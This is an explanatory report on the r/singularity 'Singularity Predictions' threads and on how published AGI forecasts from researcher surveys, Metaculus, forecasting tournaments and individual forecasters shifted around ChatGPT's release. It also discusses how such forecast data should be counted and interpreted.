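# The r/singularity "Singularity Predictions" threads and the shift in AGI forecasts after ChatGPT

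## What the prediction threads ask and what they could show

r/singularity is a discussion forum on the website Reddit, devoted to the technological singularity and to neighbouring subjects such as artificial intelligence and human enhancement. At each new year its users post in a thread titled "Singularity Predictions", giving the years in which they expect three things: artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the singularity itself. Read in order, the threads look like a ready-made record of how a community of enthusiasts changed its expectations. The natural use for such a record is to check whether the dates moved earlier after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and whether people also came to expect a shorter wait between AGI and ASI.

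The comments were not available for this report, and a search found no published count of them. Whether the threads' predicted dates moved, and in which direction, therefore remains open here, and nothing below attributes a date or an opinion to anyone who posted in them. Research on Reddit and on older AI predictions is still quite useful for working out what a count would need to look like to settle the question.

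### The three events

AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but forecasters set different thresholds for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers use a related term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for machines that outperform humans at every task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "Exceptional AGI" for systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Someone could consistently expect AI to do most paid work by 2030 but not to beat humans at every task until 2045, so a prediction like "AGI: 2030" is ambiguous without a definition. If posters' definitions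 of AGI changed from one January to the next, their dates would change too, even if they still expected AI to improve at the same rate.

ASI is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) defines it slightly more strictly, as an intelligence that "far surpasses even the smartest human in every domain".

The singularity is the vaguest of the three. It usually means a hypothetical point when technological growth accelerates beyond human control or prediction. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes it more loosely as "a point where our models break". Many writers treat the creation of superintelligence as the trigger, which would put the ASI and singularity dates close together. Others use the word for any radical upheaval caused by new technology. By 2026 some people in the industry were describing the singularity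 as already under way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July of that year that "we are now in the singularity", and a poster who agreed could reasonably answer with a past year.

The best-known forecast dates come from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He reaffirmed both dates in 2024. The 2029 prediction is unusually easy to check because Kurzweil tied it to the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, cite his prediction that a computer will pass the test by 2029 as one that needs no reinterpretation. The sixteen years between his dates are not an AGI-to-ASI gap, since 2045 is his date for the singularity. The dates are still a useful reference point, because an enthusiast who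 simply adopted them would post the same forecast every January, regardless of what AI companies had released.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the thread from the start of 2022 is the last one before the release, and the threads from the start of 2023, 2024 and 2025 came after it. People had already noticed ChatGPT by the time of the 2023 thread, about a month after the release. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that the number of people tweeting about AI each week was steady until around December 2022, when it began to climb rapidly. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly ChatGPT users in January 2023.

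A count would need to include several threads from before ChatGPT's release as well as the ones after it. If the predicted dates had already been getting earlier since, say, 2019, a further shift in 2023 might only continue that trend, and comparing 2022 with 2023 would not show this.

### Turning comments into dates

People rarely state forecasts in a form that goes straight into a spreadsheet. The closest published model for handling this is AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public statements about when human-level AI will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, commissioned the original version. Armstrong and Sotala worked from that version, which held 257 predictions, 95 of them about timelines, and gave each timeline prediction a single "median AI" date. AI Impacts, a project that studies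 AI forecasts, later trimmed the set to 65 and coded each statement with one or both of two dates:

- The *minimum probable year* (minPY) is the earliest year at which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist.
- The *maximum improbable year* (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies that AI is still less likely than not.

"AI will arrive in about 2045" sets both dates to 2045. "AI will not be here by 2080" sets only the second, to 2080, because the speaker hasn't said when AI becomes likely. Someone who remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, even though that person may well expect it centuries sooner. In a thread, the rule would give "AGI in 2030" both dates and "AGI by 2030" only a minPY. Ranges and percentages would need another rule.

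The choice of coding rule alone can shift the median by up to seven years. On the same trimmed set of statements, Armstrong and Sotala's method gives a median of 2030, while AI Impacts gets 2033 for the maxIY dates and 2037 for the minPY dates. A seven-year fall between two threads would therefore mean little if they were coded by different rules. The means are further apart, at 2046 and 2067, because a few extreme answers affect them heavily. This is the main reason to use the median, or middle date, for each year. A median can also include answers of "never", which can't be averaged, by ranking them after every date.

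Whoever codes the answers should set the rules before reading them. In *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released the original MIRI collection, Armstrong encouraged readers to decide their criteria in advance and make their own estimates from a copy that left out his. Releasing the data also helped others check the work. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the 2012 paper's finding about experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed.

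AI Impacts removed repeat predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, because it wanted a spread of separate opinions. A study of how people in the threads changed their minds would need to keep those repeats, with one answer per person per thread, linked from year to year.

Forecasts can get earlier in two senses, by date or by years remaining. If the median AGI date is 2040 in one thread and still 2040 in the next year's, the date hasn't changed but the wait has shrunk by a year. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked much alike when measured by the years remaining until AI. If forum users also tend to think in years remaining ("about fifteen years off"), their dates should move later by a year every year, and an unchanged median date would already be a sign of shortening expectations. A count should report both the date and the years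 remaining.

Work on this scale is feasible. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) measured how the content of another Reddit forum changed over time and found that predictions about future development or capabilities fell from 5.6% of posts to 1.7%. This figure shows how often people made predictions, not which dates they chose. It does suggest a complication, because if fewer people forecast as a forum ages, those who still do may differ from those who stopped.

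### How a median can fall when nobody changes their mind

The most serious problem for a simple comparison of medians is the composition effect: a group's average view changes because different people answer. Here is an invented example. Three people post AGI dates of 2035, 2040 and 2045, so the median is 2040. A year later all three return and repeat their answers, and four newcomers post 2027, 2028, 2028 and 2029. In order, the seven answers run

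2027, 2028, 2028, **2029**, 2035, 2040, 2045.

The median is now 2029. It has fallen by eleven years, and nobody has changed their mind.

The median would still be 2029 even if the three original posters had grown more cautious and each added two years to their date. It would then have moved sharply earlier even though everyone who predicted twice had moved their date later.

The mean shows where the change comes from. In the first version of the example, the returning posters average 2040 and the newcomers 2028. Newcomers make up four sevenths of the second thread, so they lower the overall mean by four sevenths of twelve years, or nearly seven years, and the returning posters contribute nothing to the change. With real answers, the same calculation would separate the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of newcomers, with a further term for people who left.

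Much the same thing has happened with the length of Reddit comments. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed more than a billion comments from 2007 to 2014. The average comment shrank by a fifth over that period. But when the researchers grouped users by the year of their first post, they found that those who stayed wrote longer comments over time. Among people who joined in 2008, the average rose by about a sixth between 2008 and 2014. The overall average fell because later arrivals wrote shorter comments and vastly outnumbered earlier users.

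r/singularity has had more than enough growth for the same thing to happen. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a page in a directory of online communities, puts the forum at roughly 4.0 million members. It lists 42,000 new members for 2021, then 1.6 million for 2023, 1.8 million for 2024 and 342,000 for 2025. There is no figure for 2022, and since the listed years already add up to slightly more than the total, the 2023 number probably includes the arrivals of 2022. The figures are rough, and most members may never go near a prediction thread. Even so, the people who could have answered in January 2024 were overwhelmingly people who had not been there in January 2022.

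Newcomers would not necessarily have answered differently from long-term users. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of the forum r/antiwork, reviews earlier research on sudden growth and describes mixed results. The horror-story forum r/NoSleep grew massively without major disruption, and other forums also changed little. But newcomers who joined the investing forum r/WallStreetBets during a growth spurt wrote in a noticeably different style from long-term users. It is also unclear whether newcomers to r/singularity would have made forecasts earlier or later on average. ChatGPT may have drawn in people who were dazzled by it, but also ordinary users with no prior attachment to the idea of a singularity, who might name later dates than the regulars.

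People also leave r/singularity. The Latin Times describes r/accelerate, another Reddit forum, as a pro-AI and pro-singularity alternative to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity. If the forecasters most enthusiastic about AI moved there, the median forecast on r/singularity would move later even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

The remedy is to follow the same usernames across threads and report their median separately. This is difficult on Reddit because people delete their accounts, and one person can run several. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) reports that about a quarter of the comments in the standard Reddit dataset come from accounts their owners have since deleted, which all appear under the same placeholder name. A matched group would probably be small and lean towards committed users, who may be the least likely to change their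 minds. It would still provide the only direct evidence in the threads that anyone had changed their mind.

### Who posts, and what they have already read

Posting a date is voluntary, and people with striking views have more reason to do it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the survey dates were on the order of a decade later, although only about half of the surveys differed clearly from the statements. People in the threads have selected themselves twice, first by joining a forum about the singularity and then by choosing to post a date. The threads' medians are therefore a poor guide to what the public or researchers think.

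This selection bias distorts comparisons over time when its strength changes. If the threads' median forecasts were always ten years too early, subtracting one year's median from another's would cancel the bias. But a burst of publicity, such as the one around ChatGPT, might change how strong the selection is. Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting sites such as Metaculus recruit people in other ways, so their results can serve as a comparison but cannot replace the missing count.

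Voting also distorts which predictions readers see. Reddit users can vote each comment up or down, and the site by default ranks comments by score and displays only the top 200. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on tens of thousands of live comments in 2013 and 2014. A single random downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37.4% on average, while a random upvote produced no comparable gain. One early downvote could therefore push an unpopular date down the page, and anyone who skimmed the top of a thread would see the dates that voters liked. Medvedev and colleagues also cite work showing that high-scoring comments tend to come early in a discussion. A proper count of the predictions would include every answer, regardless of rank.

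Even a complete count would reflect one effect of the ranking, because later posters can read earlier answers before writing their own. In Francis Galton's classic demonstration of crowd wisdom, 784 people guessed the weight of an ox independently, and their median was more accurate than the individual guesses. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), an experiment with 144 participants, even mild social influence spoiled this effect. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people who learn what others have guessed shift towards the common values, so the group appears to agree when it may be badly wrong. However, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that other studies have found gains in accuracy when people see one another's estimates.

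The independence of the answers in these threads matters more than their accuracy. Five hundred answers clustered around 2029 might reflect five hundred separate judgements, or a few dozen judgements and many dates copied from the thread or from Kurzweil. Comments are timestamped, which allows at least a crude check. If the answers from a thread's first hours vary much more than those from its last days, copying is a likely reason.

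## How forecasts moved in groups with published records

Several groups published AGI forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release. Their forecast dates mostly moved earlier, though not all at the same time, and some had already moved considerably before the release.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the largest of these comparisons by surveying people who publish in leading AI venues. It received answers from 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and from 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that the year by which the researchers collectively gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, while the year for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

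Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50% as the collective 50% year. This is not quite the same as a median of people's dates. A count of the Reddit threads would consist mostly of single dates, so the direction of change would be easier to compare with the survey than the dates themselves.

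Forecasts varied widely with the wording of the question. The HLMI question asked about every task. Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These sound like nearly the same event, but the 50% year for full automation was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, which was 48 years earlier but still 69 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations may have first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

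In 2023, respondents who had to name a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who had to name a probability for a given year. Both were shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the move towards earlier dates looks solid, but its size depends heavily on how the question was put.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved before ChatGPT. It was 2061 in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, in which the newly contacted respondents gave 2060. The date was still 2060 in 2022. The years remaining fell from 45 to about 37, mostly because six years had passed. The date for full automation moved later, from 2136 to 2164, before it moved earlier.

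So the sharp change came in the fourteen months between the last two surveys. In that period OpenAI released ChatGPT and then, in March 2023, the more capable GPT-4, and two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI. The surveys can't separate the effects of these events. The researchers' forecasts for nearer milestones changed far less than their forecasts for HLMI. Across 32 specific tasks, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later.

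The respondents were mostly different people in each survey. Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, which could have changed the results by changing the mix of respondents, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023, kept the invitation vague, and heard back from 15%. It also kept the questions almost identical between surveys.

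That makes a change of opinion among researchers the most likely explanation. The same inference would be much weaker for r/singularity, where anyone can join and post. The surveys also don't show how enthusiasts reacted. Someone who already expected AGI by 2029 could shorten their forecast by far fewer years than a researcher who expected it in 2060.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

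### Metaculus and the drop before ChatGPT

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn or lose points based on their accuracy. Forecasters can change their answers at any time, so its record shows much more precisely when opinion moved than a yearly survey or Reddit thread does.

Two of its questions concern AGI. The "weak" question is when a single AI system will be able to do a set of tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. These include solving the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "strong" question, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose it. It must also have broad expertise and enough skill with robotics to assemble a car from instructions. For both questions, the system must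 be able to explain what it does. Neither question defines AGI as the ability to perform nearly all cognitive tasks, and the robotics requirement could delay the date for the strong question even if AI's cognitive abilities improved quickly.

The first and last rows of the table below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the dates for October 2022 come from Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute.

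| When people forecast | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

On these figures, the weak date moved almost 17 years earlier in about a year, and all but two or three years of that shift happened before ChatGPT's release. The strong date moved about 26 years earlier, roughly 17 of them before the release. The exact split depends on the starting point because the forecasts fluctuated. One team in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated that the weak date moved by only six years that year.

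Alexander dates the plunge in the weak forecast to around April 2022. That month Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model that showed performance still improving with more computing power. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Few people outside the field noticed either model. Alexander finds that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then made little difference to the weak forecast.

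The strong forecast did keep falling, by eight or nine years between October 2022 and the following spring, but it's not clear that ChatGPT caused even that drop. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus median of 2039 from 2023. If that figure comes from the first weeks of the year and refers to the strong question, the date barely moved in response to ChatGPT and then dropped around the release of GPT-4. They cite 2031 for 2025, so there was little net change in the two years after that drop.

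This finding makes it harder to infer ChatGPT's influence from the Reddit threads. The 2022 thread came before PaLM and Gato as well as ChatGPT. If its dates were much later than those in the 2023 thread, the difference could be due as much to the events of April 2022 as to ChatGPT's release that November. Yearly threads can't separate the two effects unless posters explained what had changed their minds.

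Metaculus forecasts have also moved later at times. Alexander describes the weak date falling from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020. Forecasters then added back about 15 years, for no obvious reason, before the date fell sharply in 2022.

It is hard to say how much of the movement came from the same people changing their forecasts. The number of forecasters on the weak question grew from about 20 to 747, so newcomers could account for much of it. They can't account for all of it, because some regulars explained in the comments why they had revised their own dates.

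### A tournament that ended just before the release

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives an unusually clear picture of opinion just before ChatGPT. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They debated their forecasts in teams for four months and stopped updating them on 31 October 2022. Among those who answered the question on advanced AI, Hadshar reports a median date of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The question resembled the Metaculus ones, with a two-hour Turing test, a test of programming skill and an Atari game, but no robotics.

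Later evidence is less clear, because the institute's survey of the participants between November 2022 and February 2023 asked mostly different questions. In that survey, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. During the tournament, a smaller group of them had given a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare AGI to exist by 2050. The lower figure is much more likely to reflect the survey's higher bar for AGI than growing scepticism as ChatGPT took off. The survey required AI that could cheaply and fully replace human labour, or transform the world to a similar degree.

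One question that appeared in both asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100, which some forecasters treat as a sign of transformative AI. The superforecasters' median rose from 2.75% to 3%. This is only weak evidence about AGI dates, and some of them may have answered before ChatGPT came out, but it suggests that their view of the future didn't change radically over the winter.

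### Other online communities

Among these groups, the most similar to r/singularity are forums whose users already take advanced AI seriously. A 2023 survey of users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, found median forecasts of 2030 for AGI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts, and 2040 for the singularity. A later poll used similar questions on a forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Its medians were 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity.

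Different communities answered the two polls at different times, so the five-year difference doesn't show that the expected date of AGI moved later. One poll of each community can't show whether its forecast changed. The person who ran the later poll also suspected that people working on AI were more likely to vote, and that the movement as a whole expected AGI later. People use the word "singularity" loosely, so even the similar questions may not have measured the same belief.

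The polls give a rough sense of scale. Enthusiasts and close followers of AI were naming AGI dates in the 2030s or earlier while the researchers' HLMI date was still 2047. If r/singularity's regulars resembled LessWrong's users, the big shifts in the researcher surveys would be a poor guide to how the regulars' own forecasts moved.

### Two forecasters followed for years

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, have published their own AGI forecasts for years, so shifts in their dates can't come from a change in who is forecasting. The table, a selection from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, shows the year by which each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

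| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | no record |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

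Kokotajlo's forecast had moved about forty years earlier by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The early entries are a little shaky because Lifland worked out the first two from probabilities Kokotajlo had given for 2040, and the November 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return" rather than to AGI. Even so, ChatGPT can't have caused such a large change before its release. The drop to 2027 in December 2022 fits the timing of the release much better, but Kokotajlo had recently started working at OpenAI. In a pre-ChatGPT comment that Alexander quotes, Kokotajlo says the new job prompted a serious rethink, and adds that "splashy events" often lead people to revisit forecasts they could have revised earlier.

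Lifland's record fits a ChatGPT effect better, though imperfectly. Lifland moved the forecast from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, after AI models had done much better than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 it had moved to 2038. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks the reason was probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4. Lifland next changed the forecast to 2035, partly because of time spent with people who expected AGI sooner.

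Then both moved their forecasts later during 2025, Kokotajlo from 2027 to 2030 and Lifland from 2031 to 2035. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, 2027 was the year the forecasters thought most likely, but their medians were later. Some newspapers compared that year with the new medians, which made the reversal look bigger than it was. A Reddit comment that just says "AGI 2027" is ambiguous in the same way, because the poster might mean either the most likely year or the year by which AGI is more likely than not.

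In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates were only slightly earlier than before.

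*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest change, which came on 10 November. All the project's forecasters now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, the project's usual stand-in for AGI, would arrive before 2028. Ten months earlier, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had been the end of 2030 and Lifland's the start of 2035.

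The main reason was a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Under the project's own model, such a large AI-driven speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's more aggressive assumptions. Other forecasters also reconsidered, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected responses from sceptics and several new forecasts, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030.

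Two professional AI forecasters can't represent a forum with millions of members. But their forecast dates moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, and a yearly thread would have recorded only some of those changes. In a January 2026 thread, both forecasters' dates would have been near the furthest out they had been since early 2024 or before, ten months before their sharpest move toward earlier dates.

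Other forecasters still gave much later dates in 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and superforecasters whose median AGI date was 2050 when they answered in April and May, before the METR report. Their definition required AI to beat experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. Their later date may not reflect well-placed caution, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had been among the worst at anticipating the previous 18 months. Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" that October without defining AGI.

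## Whether ChatGPT and later models justified earlier dates

Many forecasts moved earlier, but that doesn't show the change was justified. People can move a date up because they have learned something about AI, or because a popular product has them thinking about AI more. Research on Reddit gives a partial picture of what its users discussed in the months after ChatGPT's release.

### What Reddit users talked about

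*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* covers 33,912 comments from 388 Reddit forums, posted between ChatGPT's release and 8 June 2023. The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "artificial intelligence", then used a program called BERTopic to group comments with similar meanings and pick out the words typical of each group. They labelled the main groups by hand.

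r/singularity was the largest single source, with 6,797 comments from 2,674 people, or a fifth of the sample. Across all the forums, the most common of the 232 topics was the consciousness and intelligence of AI, with 1,488 comments. Another 701 comments fell under "AGI and GPT Models", a topic whose typical words include both "agi" and "asi".

The study did not measure forecast dates. Even in its example comment for the AGI topic, the commenter only asks whether OpenAI would build GPT-5 from scratch or upgrade the previous model. Because the sample begins on the day of the release, the study also can't show whether people talked about AGI less before then.

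The researchers also had a ChatGPT model label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. Comments about AGI and GPT models were more often positive than negative, as were r/singularity's comments overall, while those about AI consciousness leaned negative. These labels are weak evidence about timelines, because someone can feel positive about AI and still expect AGI in 2060. One negative commenter argued that GPT-4 relays information well without understanding any of it, and published authors are divided on this question too.

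### The argument for moving dates earlier

Bubeck and colleagues made the best-known early claim for GPT-4. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites them for the view that "sparks" of AGI were already visible in 2023. The model's breadth impressed people. Earlier AI systems had mostly done one kind of thing well, but a single language model could write code, answer exam questions and hold a conversation.

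Todd made a more detailed case in March 2025, arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. It relied on four sources of progress:

- *Pretraining*, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.
- *Reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for getting things right.
- *Test-time compute*, the extra computing power it uses to work on a problem before answering.
- *Agent scaffolding*, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

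Todd expected all four to keep producing progress through 2028, and wrote in October 2026 that so far they had. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rely heavily on the second and third. On this view, ChatGPT was one product of a longer trend, and a disappointing chatbot would not invalidate the case for an early date.

How far any new model should move a forecast depends on how much likelier it was in a world where AGI is close than in one where AGI is far off. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2040. They also think a model as good as GPT-4 had an 80% chance of appearing by 2023 if AGI is coming early, and a 40% chance if it is coming late. (The numbers are invented.) Once the model appears, their probability of early AGI should be

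(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

If they had thought the model equally likely either way, the answer would have stayed at 0.5, however impressive the model was. Much of the argument about chatbots is about those two likelihoods. Bubeck and colleagues thought GPT-4 showed something one would mainly expect on the way to AGI. Sceptics think a system can be that fluent and still be very far from AGI.

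### Why sceptics were less impressed

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* lists several sceptics who call current methods structurally incapable of reaching AGI. Others doubt that AI learns the way people do. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, collected many such opinions in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review from around the start of 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that AI would learn as well as a human in five to twenty years. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, did not expect large language models to stay at the leading edge of AI for more than a decade. If they are right, a model trained on most of the internet might still be poor at learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples, and its exam results wouldn't show this.

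Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, gives a small example of a failure that fluency can hide. One of them likes to play rock-paper-scissors with new chatbots and asks the chatbot to go first. It names its choice and loses every round. When asked why it keeps losing, it suggests that its opponent must be good at reading robot minds. The chatbot can produce the rules and the banter but misses that both players are supposed to choose at the same time. One game doesn't show what newer models can do, but it shows why a fluent answer is weak evidence of common sense.

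Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the best-known economic version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades, because people and organisations take that long to change how they work.

Their position is compatible with fast technical progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think institutions will set the pace of change. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so someone has to find faster ways to test drugs before patients see much benefit.

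### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. In jessicata's collection, the programmer Victor Taelin defines it as an algorithm that can prove theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, as well as he can. The AI researcher Andrew Critch defines it as AI that can replace people in most jobs, weighted by how much power the jobs carry, for less than a human costs. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and thinks it is decades away or longer. An AI breakthrough in mathematics should therefore affect a forecast that uses Taelin's definition much more than one that uses Critch's.

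Success on tests may not carry over to open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but when they had frontier AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers call these first results and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

One version of this gap has closed in mathematics. Todd had expected new insights to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with known answers that a computer can check, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of open problems, so it can do original work. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so Kapoor and colleagues could accept all of this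 and still doubt that an AI agent can decide which research is worth doing, or run a department.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the same disagreement between Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores reveal about the distance to AGI, and less about how quickly the scores will rise, so another year of record results wouldn't bring their forecasts much closer together.

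If the underlying trend hasn't changed, how much a new product should change a forecast depends on what a person knew before its release. ChatGPT surprised people who had never used a language model. Anyone who had followed GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in the spring of 2022 had already seen most of what made it impressive, so they had less reason to change their date. This difference is another reason to separate r/singularity's regulars from its newcomers.

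The same caution applies to disappointing products. When OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations in 2025, some people took this as support for the "normal technology" view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggested in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had adopted their view for that reason might not have understood it. Their argument was about how technology spreads through society, so one weak release hardly affected it.

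Reactions on Reddit would be a particularly poor guide to whether a new model justified an earlier AGI date. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured how opinion changed around model releases in 668,063 posts from 20 forums, most of them devoted to a particular company or product. The study did not include r/singularity or measure forecast dates. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points, partly because people missed GPT-4o, the model it replaced. When GPT-4o came out in 2024, the biggest change was a surge in complaints that the voice and camera features OpenAI had demonstrated weren't available yet. Opinion turned negative most sharply after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, when many new users ran into errors and outages. These complaints give little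 reason to move an AGI date in either direction.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

jessicata reviewed predictions about 2025 and found that eight of the eleven with a verdict were too optimistic about AI's abilities or expected effects that didn't appear. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, but the best model reached 37.2%. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a set of tasks agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

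Todd's review instead found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Todd had joined LEAP, a forecasting panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In August 2025 Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected but turned out far too low. Of Todd's five scored forecasts for the panel, three came out within the range given and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

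The results conflict partly because the samples were chosen differently. jessicata gathered statements that had caught people's attention, and points out that people who make bold public predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from it. LEAP asks everyone on its panel the same questions, including people who would never have volunteered a prediction. Todd's own forecasts are a small set from one person, so the panel's results are stronger evidence.

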